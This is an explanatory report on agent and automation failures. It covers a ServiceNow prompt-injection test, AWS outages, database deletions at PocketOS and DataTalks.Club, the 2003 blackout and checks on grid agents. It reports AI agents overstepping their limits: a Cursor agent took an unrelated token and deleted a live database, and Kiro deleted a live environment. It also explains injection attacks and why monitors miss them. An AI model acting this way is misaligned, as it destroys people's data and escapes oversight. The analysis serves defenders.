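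The argument for holding customers responsible is that they control every setting involved. They can require approval for each action, put agents in separate teams or turn discovery off. ServiceNow also can't know in advance which agents a company wants to work together. In a Q&A post for customers, Ashley Snyder gave "choice and flexibility" as the reason for not turning guardrails on by default. ServiceNow's security chief, Ben de Bont, similarly attributed this year's publicised incidents to AI "deployed without the right controls", according to ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*.

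But Costello says that most administrators don't realise the discovery components exist, and customers can't choose a setting they don't know about. ServiceNow can protect every new customer at once by changing a default.

ServiceNow did treat another of AppOmni's findings as a flaw. BodySnatcher, which AppOmni reported in October 2025, let someone without a login impersonate a user and run agents in that user's name. ServiceNow patched it, and SC Media's *ServiceNow patches critical AI Platform vulnerability enabling user impersonation* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. In the Now Assist test, by contrast, the platform identified the administrator correctly but did not check who had written the instruction.

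A false login is easier to call a bug because the software has broken its own rules, but the two cases overlap. TechInformed reports that the public record of BodySnatcher classes the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which also describes an agent that sorts tickets with an administrator's full permissions.

It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for its own choices. ServiceNow chose to group agents automatically and make them discoverable, and it is reasonable to call that a design flaw. A customer that reads the warning and still lets a tool change records without approval has also made a mistake.

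### Which defaults have changed

Agents still use the permissions of whoever starts them, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026. The main improvement is role filtering, which lets an agent inherit only some of that person's roles (bundles of permissions). Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says role filtering became a required setting in December 2025. An administrator must now choose which roles the agent can inherit, but could presumably still choose powerful ones.

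| Setting | Around the time of the finding | Later default | Effect on Costello's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions an agent uses | Those of the person who starts it | The same | None |
| Role filtering | Not available | Required | Stops it if the chosen roles can't open the confidential ticket |
| Who may start an agent | Anyone, unless a rule restricted it | Nobody without a rule, on new installations only | None, because the administrator would have access |
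| Injection filter | Logged attempts, with blocking optional | Blocks and logs, with some exceptions | Stops it if the filter recognises the text |

The March 2026 edition of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes the change to the filter. The exceptions include custom skills, which are functions that customers build and must configure separately. Companies that upgrade an older installation must opt in to the stricter rule on who may start an agent.

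ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, from March 2026, still describes a "Discoverable" switch but doesn't give its default setting, so it is less clear whether discovery has changed. Administrators must select which chat assistants can use an agent. If they select the same assistant for a harmless agent and a powerful one, the two may still end up in the same team.

But the release that made role filtering compulsory also began turning on some agents by default for new customers, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*.

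### Three defences against the same attack

Costello's attack works only if the agents' tools run without approval. He recommends supervised execution for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that a person must approve each action first. ServiceNow also suggests supervised execution for sensitive actions.

The value of supervision depends on what the approval request shows. An administrator who has just asked an agent to process a ticket would probably approve "Update this ticket?". A request that showed the new text and the ticket it came from would reveal the attack. The variants that sent email or changed someone's role would be easier to catch, because sorting a ticket requires neither. But someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. A platform setting, off by default, can also remove supervision from all of an agent's tools if at least one of them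 is unsupervised.

Putting the two agents in separate teams would have stopped the attack in the test, because the sorting agent could not have found the agent that changed records. But Costello concedes that separation only limits an attack to what the agents in one team can do. A sorting agent that saves the category it chooses still needs some way to change tickets. A company could give it a tool that only sets the category, which the agent couldn't use to copy confidential text.

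Monitoring would have had a clear sign that something was wrong, because the administrator asked for one ticket to be sorted and the agents copied text from another. AppOmni sells a product, AgentGuard, that looks for such departures from the original task. But if an alert arrives after the text is copied, the attacker already has it. ServiceNow warns that a single prompt injection could do damage before a person intervenes.

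Automatic shutdowns are faster, but they only work if they are set to detect the right problem. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* describes a "kill switch" for runaway agents that by default only issues a warning. It takes effect after 25 records have each had five triggers, or at least 125 triggers in all, while Costello's attack needed only one. Another limit stops an agent that updates the same record five times in 15 minutes. Both are useful against loops like Knight Capital's but would miss a single theft.

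Many companies could not respond automatically even to a good alert. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, surveyed more than 3,700 security leaders, and 66% said they could not act automatically when an agent behaved abnormally. Only 19% could see more than 90% of their agents in real time.

### A purchasing agent whose logs look normal

If none of these defences stops an attack, someone has to reconstruct it from the logs. A hypothetical purchasing agent in the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how difficult that can be. An attacker who controls one of the agent's minor tools can use the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The company reviewed the agent's permissions only once, when deploying it, and other agents came to rely on its results.

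The agencies don't provide sample logs, but the steps they describe suggest what an auditor would find in a typical set.

| Step | What the auditor would see | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access | An administrator's approval | Whether the agent still needs that access |
| The attacker takes over the tool | Nothing, if the tool runs outside the company's monitoring | The change of control |
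| The tool sends the agent a request | A routine response from an approved tool | The wording, if the log records only that the call succeeded |
| The agent changes a contract | An edit by an account with the right to make it | The person who asked for the edit, if there was one |
| The agent approves a payment | An approved payment that matches the contract | Any sign that the contract was altered to fit |
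| Other agents process the payment | Normal work on an approved payment | Any independent check |

Every entry in the middle column would be accurate, but the payment entry is the most misleading. Auditors often compare a payment with its contract, but an attacker who can change both can make them match. The supplier's own copy of the contract would reveal the change, because the agent has no access to it.

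Costello's test would leave a similarly misleading record. Now Assist keeps separate tables of agents' plans, their conversations with users and the tools they ran, and it keeps the tool records for 13 months. An auditor who connected the three could see that a request to sort one ticket had led an agent to copy text from another ticket. But because the agent was acting for the administrator, the ticket's history would probably name the administrator. The copied text also replaced the planted instruction in the ticket's description. Unless the platform had kept the earlier version, the administrator would appear to have pasted confidential text into a stranger's ticket.

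An agent with enough access can also remove the evidence. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the employee is authorized to request the log cleanup.

Even complete logs cover only the channels a company knows about. An auditor trying to reconstruct the July 2026 test in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face would have needed to know about the message board the agents shared.

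## Two outages at Amazon Web Services, one with an AI agent and one without

In the ServiceNow test, an agent could copy a confidential ticket because it was acting with an administrator's permissions. Borrowed permissions also contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a live system while working with an engineer's access. Amazon blames the access and says the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

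AWS rents out computing power, storage and databases, and Retail Banker International puts its share of the world market at up to 30%. Two months before the Kiro incident, AWS had a much larger outage, caused by conventional automation. Comparing the two outages helps separate the problems an AI agent adds from those that already existed.

### How a database service lost its address

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses. A program looks up a service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets back the addresses it can connect to. If the service's entry is empty, programs that look it up can't connect, even if the service is running normally.

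DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, its domain name points to many load balancers, machines that distribute incoming requests. Software constantly updates the DNS entries as some load balancers fail and AWS adds others.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a handoff between two programs. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each domain name and the share of traffic each load balancer should get. The Enactor applies the plans. Three copies of it run independently in separate zones, so that one failure doesn't stop the updates.

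Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the names one at a time, and tries again if another Enactor is busy with the same name. This usually takes so little time that the check is still true at the end. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. With invented plan numbers, the sequence went like this:

1. The slow Enactor picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99 and starts work.
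2. While it keeps retrying, the Planner writes many more plans.
3. A second Enactor picks up plan 140, applies it to every name and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main name and replaces plan 140 with plan 100.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now the live plan for that name, and all of the name's addresses disappear with it.

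The slow Enactor's check was correct at first but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. The clean-up selected plans for deletion by age, and evidently nothing stopped it from deleting one that was in use. AWS calls this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate programs happen to act in a particular order. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

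### From a missing address to a day of failures

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, which was 7:48 on Monday morning in Britain. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within an hour and restored DynamoDB's addresses by 2:25 a.m. The outage lasted more than 14 hours because other services had broken in the meantime.

| Pacific time | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB | Its name led to no address |
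| 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB returned, but customers still couldn't start new virtual servers | The software that manages the physical machines had lost track of many of them, and reconnecting to all of them at once overloaded it |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers started, but some had no network connection | A backlog of network settings |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some load balancers began refusing connections | Health checks failed on servers still waiting for their settings |
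| 7:04 a.m. | Call-centre software and a service that runs customers' code failed again | The load balancer faults had spread to them |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovered | |

Engineers had no established procedure for the overload at 2:25 a.m. They tried several remedies, and almost two hours later they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines.

Two of the knock-on failures were also unverified handoffs. The health checks marked working load balancers as failed, and other software removed them from DNS. That software restored them when the next check succeeded, and the repeated switching overloaded the health checks. Engineers ended the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic removal.

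AWS's customer support site failed in a different way. AWS had designed the site to keep working if a certain account-data system failed to respond. Instead, the system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching online banking. MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem* reports that the website of the tax authority, HMRC, went down and that National Rail and the London Stock Exchange Group's data feed also had failures. Customers of the Australian bank ANZ had problems on and off for much of the day. The Paypers (2025) also lists the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood among the affected companies. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints from users, logged more than 6.5 million reports about over 1,000 companies. These reports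 show how widely people noticed the outage but don't measure its cost.

AWS announced at 11:35 a.m. British time that it had fully dealt with the DNS fault, Nation.Cymru reported. The last of the main services recovered almost 11 hours later.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can lose when health checks fail, and to add new tests of the recovery step that had collapsed under load.

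### What Kiro did in December

There is much less evidence about the second incident, in December. AWS commits to publishing a technical summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers, and as of July 2026 its most recent summary was for the October outage. Outsiders know about the December incident only from the Financial Times' unnamed sources and Amazon's replies.

Four people described the incident to the newspaper. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report of 20 February 2026.

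| Question | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A user error, in which AI tools were involved by coincidence |
| Whose permissions did Kiro have? | The operator's | The engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected |
| Did a second person have to approve? | No, though AWS would normally require it | Peer review became mandatory afterwards |
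| How long did it last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| How far did it reach? | A system that customers used | One service in one of two regions in mainland China |

The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Its failure doesn't stop a customer's own website or payments, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon's reply is specific on this point, and nothing in the newspaper's account contradicts it. The incident was small, since customers were missing a cost report for 13 hours in one of AWS's 39 regions.

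Several Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another of the company's tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore leaves open whether an AI tool contributed to the outage.

### Is access control to blame?

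Amazon argues that a misconfigured role caused the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with commands typed by hand. Kiro's attempt to delete the environment would have failed if the role had not allowed deletion, and an engineer using the same role could have deleted it without AI.

All of that is true, but it explains only why the deletion was possible, since the role didn't require one. An engineer fixing a fault in a live system would usually try a smaller repair before deleting the whole environment, although nobody can know what the engineer in this case would have done. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and Amazon doesn't discuss that choice in its reply.

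Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting. So either someone had changed the setting and nobody saw the deletion before it happened, or someone saw the request and approved it. Amazon hasn't said which, but a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that the setting had been changed.

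Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures. A useful study would compare outages per thousand changes made by agents and by people, for changes of similar difficulty. Only Amazon has those records, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Kiro.

The Decoder's objection that the new safeguards fit poorly with Amazon's explanation is weak, because a company would sensibly add peer review after a purely human mistake too. The safeguards do suggest that one engineer, or any agent using that engineer's access, could previously change this system alone.

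### What Amazon has changed since

AWS trained its staff and introduced mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers use). The Stack noted that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon and the engineer then starts an agent, nobody has reviewed what the agent decides to do. Peer review would have stopped the December deletion only if the reviewer had seen that step.

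In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed this, saying it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

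Internal documents seen by CNBC fall somewhere between the two accounts. In them, a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). He also wrote that good practice for using generative AI was not yet fully established. Extra friction need not mean a formal sign-off, so both accounts could be partly right. An early version of one document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted that line before the meeting the document was written for.

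Amazon accepts that AI tools played a part in one of the March incidents. An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as unrelated to AI, because it says its systems let one person's mistake spread too far.

This was an unverified handoff of out-of-date information to a person. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but an old page often has a date or a reference to a system that no longer exists, and a summary can leave out such clues. If the tool had shown the page's age with its answer, the engineer would have had a reason to check. Reviewing AI-written code would not have helped, because the incident involved none. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance but gives no details.

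### A database deleted in nine seconds

Outsiders know far more about a deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder and the company that hosted its data both published accounts, which agree on most of the facts.

On Friday 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. A login failed because the credentials didn't match. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent looked for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. It used that credential to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

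Crane had created the credential, a token, to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete data. He says Railway offered no way to limit a token by action, environment or resource. Railway disputes part of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that developers could already create tokens for a single project and environment, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

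A token that worked only in staging would have protected the live data, but one limited to the live environment, where a company manages the domains its customers use, might not have. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a developer can use them, and he doesn't mention restricting them to one kind of action.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be gone as well. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

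Railway kept another set of backups at a separate site in case of fires and hardware failures, but customers couldn't see them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Once he was in touch with Railway's chief executive, staff restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

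When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway already kept it for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but it carried out a program's deletion request immediately. Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread, a Railway employee explained it to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the deletion of backups.

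### When the facts change after the decision

The agent at PocketOS made no checks, so none could go out of date. A deletion two months before the PocketOS incident more closely resembles the October outage. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in alexeyondata, the operator of the online course site DataTalks.Club describes how the coding agent Claude Code deleted his live system on 26 February 2026.

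He managed his AWS resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. He had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began building duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

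The agent replaced the current file with the old one. It then announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything on the list. By then the list contained the live database, but the operator thought it contained only duplicates, so the command seemed logical to him and he didn't intervene. The automatic backups disappeared too, but AWS found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

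Both the agent and the Enactor acted on a decision that had been sound a little earlier. The operator's choices also contributed. The agent had advised him to keep the new project separate from the course site, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

| | AWS, October | AWS, December | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of the check | The plan was no longer the newest when the Enactor applied it | Not known | No check took place | The list changed before the command ran |
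| Source of authority | AWS built the Enactors to change these records | An engineer's overly broad role | A token made for another job | The operator's own access |
| Reach | Over 1,000 companies | One service in one region | One company and its rental firms | One course site |
| Recovery | Over 14 hours | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | Over 30 hours | 24 hours |

The most widespread failure involved no AI agent. It spread because so many other services depended on DynamoDB, and an agent that emptied the same DNS record would have caused much the same damage. The incidents with agents stayed small because the agents had access to smaller systems. Recovery at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also depended on copies that the customers didn't know existed and could not have counted on.

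### What ordinary engineering would fix, and what it would not

Engineers could have prevented most of this damage without knowing anything about AI. An Enactor can compare its plan with the live one as it makes each change, and stop if its own is older. A clean-up program can skip any plan in use. A hosting company can delay every deletion, and its customers can keep a backup somewhere that the same command can't reach. The operator of DataTalks.Club now keeps such a backup, and a program loads his latest one every night to check that it works.

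The remaining difference is that the agent can choose its next step. An Enactor can either apply a plan or start a clean-up. The October fault was hard to foresee, but engineers can list the orders in which three Enactors might do those two things and test the risky ones. A coding agent may try anything its access allows, so engineers can't list its possible actions in the same way.

The PocketOS case shows most clearly how an agent differs from a conventional script. A script stops and reports an error when a login fails. The PocketOS agent searched for another way in and found a token that nobody had given it for the task. Developers can't simply remove this behaviour, because agents are useful partly for their ability to work around obstacles.

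Abdelwahab adds that a person who makes a serious mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. He offers no data, and Railway has an interest in blaming the agent. Knight Capital's staff also made their problem worse while trying to fix it, so any difference between people and agents here is one of degree.

Written instructions did little to limit the agent at PocketOS. When asked to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule concerned git, a program for managing versions of code, and didn't mention storage volumes. A language model's later explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted. Even a better-worded rule would have depended on the model to follow it, while Railway's 48-hour delay works whatever the model does.

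Amazon's argument about access therefore supports a stricter conclusion than the company draws. An overly broad role may do no harm for years if the engineers who hold it know which systems to leave alone. Once an agent uses the role, the engineers' knowledge no longer protects those systems, so the permissions have to be right. This is why each agent should get only the permissions its task needs, a rule called least privilege.

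Some tasks require the power to delete, and for those a person has to approve the specific target. The DataTalks.Club operator saw the command and didn't object, because its name didn't show what it would delete. He probably would have objected to a request to delete "the live course database, 1,943,200 answers". He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself, which is safer but gives up much of the time the agent saved.

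A delay before deletion protects data better than it protects a service. If Railway's 48-hour delay had been in place in April, PocketOS could have restored its database as soon as someone noticed the deletion, but the rental firms would still have been without their bookings until then. In October, AWS had lost no database, and its customers could not reach DynamoDB until engineers rebuilt the missing addresses.

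## Electricity grids and industrial plants: agents near physical controls

Engineers can often recover data after a cloud outage, but they can't restore the hours customers spent without electricity. Shortly after 4 p.m. Eastern time on 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million residents and cut off 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

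No AI was involved. For almost four hours, people and conventional software passed on incomplete, outdated or wrong information about the grid, or ignored correct information.

### Four hours of failed handoffs

The blackout started in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional body, the Midwest ISO (MISO), monitored the networks of FirstEnergy and other utilities. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid, which another regional body, PJM, monitored.

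MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to estimate voltages and the flow of power on each line. A second program used the result to test what would happen if one more line or power plant failed. FirstEnergy didn't routinely run such tests. Both of MISO's programs needed accurate information about which lines were in service.

| Time | What happened | What went wrong in the handoff |
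|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator produced an unusable result | The program had not received the news that a line was out of service |
| About 13:00 | An analyst corrected the line's status, ran the program by hand and went to lunch | He had switched off its automatic runs, due every five minutes, and forgot to switch them back on |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled | Operators received no more alarms, and no warning that the alarms had stopped |
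| 14:32 | AEP called about a shared line that had briefly disconnected at 14:27 | FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and didn't pursue the matter |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The server running the alarm software failed, followed by its backup | Both failures paged the computer staff, who didn't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The first of three main lines failed | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO recognised the failure |
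| 15:08 | Computer staff restarted the server and believed they had fixed it | They didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the alarms didn't |
| 15:19 | AEP called again about the shared line | FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem |
| 15:32 | The second main line failed | Four minutes later MISO warned FirstEnergy what would happen if that line failed |
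| 15:41 | The shared line failed for good | AEP and PJM were still discussing how to reduce its load |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that nothing was updating | This was the first time they heard that the alarms had failed |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line failed, and outages spread across the region | MISO's programs had returned to normal operation only two minutes earlier |

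The three main lines failed because they touched overgrown trees. The bad handoffs didn't cause those failures, but they took away the time in which the operators could have responded. After the first line failed, the grid could no longer safely lose another, and industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore that margin. The next line failed after 26 minutes. The breach was under way from 15:05 until about 15:45, when FirstEnergy's operators began to recognise it.

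By 15:46 the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The Task Force calculated that cutting off some demand before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service.

### Why the operators discounted good information

An alarm system that reports only problems looks the same when it is broken as when the grid is healthy. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for its own failure. A regular test signal would have revealed the failure, provided a separate program raised a warning whenever the signal did not arrive. Switching to the backup server did not fix the problem because the alarm software was still stalled when it moved there, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

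The calls from AEP, a neighbouring utility, were genuine, accurate and up to date. FirstEnergy's operator checked them against his own alarms, which had stopped working. To check them properly, he would have needed a source that didn't depend on the same computers, such as a technician at the substation.

FirstEnergy's false reassurance also misled AEP. An AEP technician had confirmed at a substation that the line had disconnected, but after FirstEnergy said it saw no problem, AEP treated the equipment's records of the event as a "fluke".

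At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree cause a fault, but named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on that line, so the report of a real failure added to the confusion.

Some information arrived in a form that was hard to use. MISO received a signal when the first main line failed, but its screens showed only that certain circuit breakers had changed position. An operator had to look up which line the breakers belonged to, and nobody linked the breakers to the failed line until that evening.

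### The layers between advice and a circuit breaker

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. It usually has several layers, and the effect of a bad handoff depends on which layer it reaches. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each layer. The table groups these uses by what each layer does on a grid or in a plant.

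| Layer | What it does | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Business systems | Plan work and analyse data from the plant | Language models and agents that improve business processes |
| Advice to operators | Recommends an action that a person may take | Models that predict maintenance needs or support decisions |
| Supervisory control | Sends commands to equipment across a site or network | Models that spot early signs of a fault and alert operators |
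| Local controllers | Keep a pump, generator or other machine within set limits | Small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| Protective relays and safety systems | Disconnect or shut down equipment in danger | None listed |

A protective relay measures conditions on its own line and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. It operates without a command from an operator or control room, so a bad handoff upstream can't delay it. In 2003, relays disconnected the lines that had touched trees, even though FirstEnergy's alarms had failed.

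But relays protect equipment, not the supply of electricity. After the Sammis-Star line was lost, other lines became overloaded, and relays disconnected lines and generators one after another to prevent damage. An agent that sends a bad switching command could similarly cut power to a city without damaging any transformers.

### Where agents are used and where they are only tested

According to CISA's guidance, predictive models typically work in the operational layers and language models in business systems, sometimes with data exported from the control network. Most agents in industry therefore probably don't control physical equipment directly. The guidance doesn't name the companies that use these models or distinguish current uses from potential ones, so neither it nor the Deloitte survey of American utilities can show how many agents control equipment.

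An agent can affect equipment without direct access to it, for example by writing a work order that a person or another agent carries out. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that receives a tampered work order to open a heavily loaded line. The command is correctly formatted but could overload other lines or cut off part of the network.

Researchers have already built agents that do more than advise. Four of the five earlier systems that Rafy compares can carry out actions, and none of the five is reported to have a fixed check on each action's physical effect before it takes place. The comparison doesn't cover whether utilities use these systems, and one of the four, PowerAgent, comes from a self-described road map. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, similarly rates the checks in one system as partial and those in another as only implicit.

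In July 2026, the US Department of Energy released a testbed for evaluating agents in operational technology, according to Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026). Xia also cites an experiment in which attackers held extended conversations with a team of language-model operators in a simulated nuclear control room. The team lost control of critical safety functions.

CISA, Rafy and Xia report no physical outage caused by a handoff between AI agents. Their evidence of what agents might do to a grid comes from simulations and known weaknesses in the technology.

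### Agents on simulated grids

Agents can solve many grid problems when their data is accurate. *Grid-Agent* (2025) used a planning agent and a validation agent to correct overloads and voltage problems on simulated networks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 succeeded in every case, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano had a low success rate. Newer models have since replaced all four.

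A harder test, *RestoreBench* (2026), gave models 46 grid snapshots for which the power-flow calculation had failed. This calculation works out how electricity divides among the lines. Each model had to find and correct whatever prevented a solution. Agents with tools generally did better than a chatbot. Some agents failed because they chose invalid actions or ran out of time, and DeepSeek V3.2 often didn't give its final answer in the required format.

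Software can easily reject an answer in the wrong format, but catching a dangerous command in the right format takes a different check. Rafy tested several such checks on a simulated network with 20 lines. A random process, not a language model, chose the commands in the 1,000 trials. Half of the trials represented an agent under attack. In those 500, the process was set to pick an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it did so 421 times.

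| Check before execution | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Correct format and permitted values | 421 |
| Filter for visible signs of prompt injection | 210 |
| Power-flow calculation and operating limits | 0 |

The power-flow check calculated what state the network would be in after each command and rejected any that would overload a line, cut off part of the grid or break another limit. It blocked no safe commands and almost always took less than half a millisecond. A real grid has many more lines, but speed seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to using the check there.

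Rafy used the same calculation and data as the check to decide which commands counted as unsafe, so the check's acceptance of none of them is less impressive than it looks. The more useful test gave the check wrong data. When the lines could carry 20% less than its records stated, it accepted 30% of the unsafe commands. With errors of up to 20% in the demand at each location, it accepted 5.6%. Errors in demand can partly cancel out, while the errors in line ratings all made the grid look stronger than it was.

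### A switching plan based on an outdated line status

Suppose four identical lines supply a town that uses 100 MW, and each line can carry 55 MW. Line C fails at 2 p.m. A monitoring agent's last update is from before the failure, so it tells a planning agent that all four lines are in service. A maintenance crew needs line A switched off, and the planning agent proposes doing so.

Grid operators normally require that the network can survive the loss of any one line. The plan meets this rule only if line C still works.

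| | Old status: four lines in service | True status: line C has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switching | 25 MW on each line | 33 MW on each of three lines |
| After line A opens | 33 MW on each of three lines | 50 MW on each of two lines |
| After one more line fails | 50 MW on each of two lines | 100 MW on one line, or 182% of its limit |
| Result | The town keeps its supply | A relay disconnects the last line, and the town loses power |

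The town notices nothing until another line fails, perhaps days later.

A fresh power-flow calculation catches errors in the planning agent's reasoning. If the agent had proposed opening both A and B, the calculation would have shown that losing one of the other two lines would overload the last one. If it uses current demand, the calculation also catches a plan that was safe in the morning but is unsafe at the afternoon's higher demand.

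If the calculation takes the status of line C from the same monitoring agent, it will produce the results in the left-hand column and the plan will pass. The calculation is correct, but its input describes an earlier state of the network, so running it again or having another agent run it will give the same answer.

Both outcomes occurred in MISO's software in 2003. One tool still treated the first failed line as available, so it didn't predict that losing the second would cause an overload. The state estimator wrongly treated a different line as working, but it also used measured power flows. Those measurements didn't fit a network with that line in service, so the program failed to reach a solution.

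The same comparison would work in the example, where the meter on line B should read 25 MW with four lines in service but reads 33 MW. Software can put the plan on hold when the difference is larger than normal measurement error.

The mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong. When MISO found that its estimator had failed again, an engineer traced the problem to the right line, but an operator mistakenly told him that the line was in service. MISO confirmed the line's true status with PJM only at about 15:30, some 50 minutes after discovering the failure. In the example, the quickest way to settle the question would be to read the position of line C's breakers directly or ask whoever operates the other end.

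The check can also go out of date while the plan waits for approval, as the slow Enactor's check did at AWS, so it must run again just before the breaker opens.

### What independent readings add

Xia used a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations to measure the difference between checking with the same data and checking with independent data. Too much solar power can push the voltage above its limit, so the operator caps how much each installation may export. The agent had to decide whether to raise some of those caps.

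The 1,654 test requests were deliberately difficult. Every safe request would bring the highest voltage to within 1% of the limit, and every unsafe one would take it only slightly over. In the main attack, an attacker falsified the data from the solar installations so that an unsafe request looked safe. The check also used this data, and it included a test for inconsistent measurements.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
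|---|---|---|
| Power-flow calculation only | 100% | 2% |
| With a test for inconsistent data | 95% | 3% |
| With a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| With a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| With four independent meter readings and a small trial | 3% | 22% |

The independent check read smart meters at four points where the request was expected to raise the voltage most. It added the predicted rise to each reading and rejected the request if the total was over the limit. Otherwise, it carried out a quarter or half of the change and compared the actual rise with the prediction.

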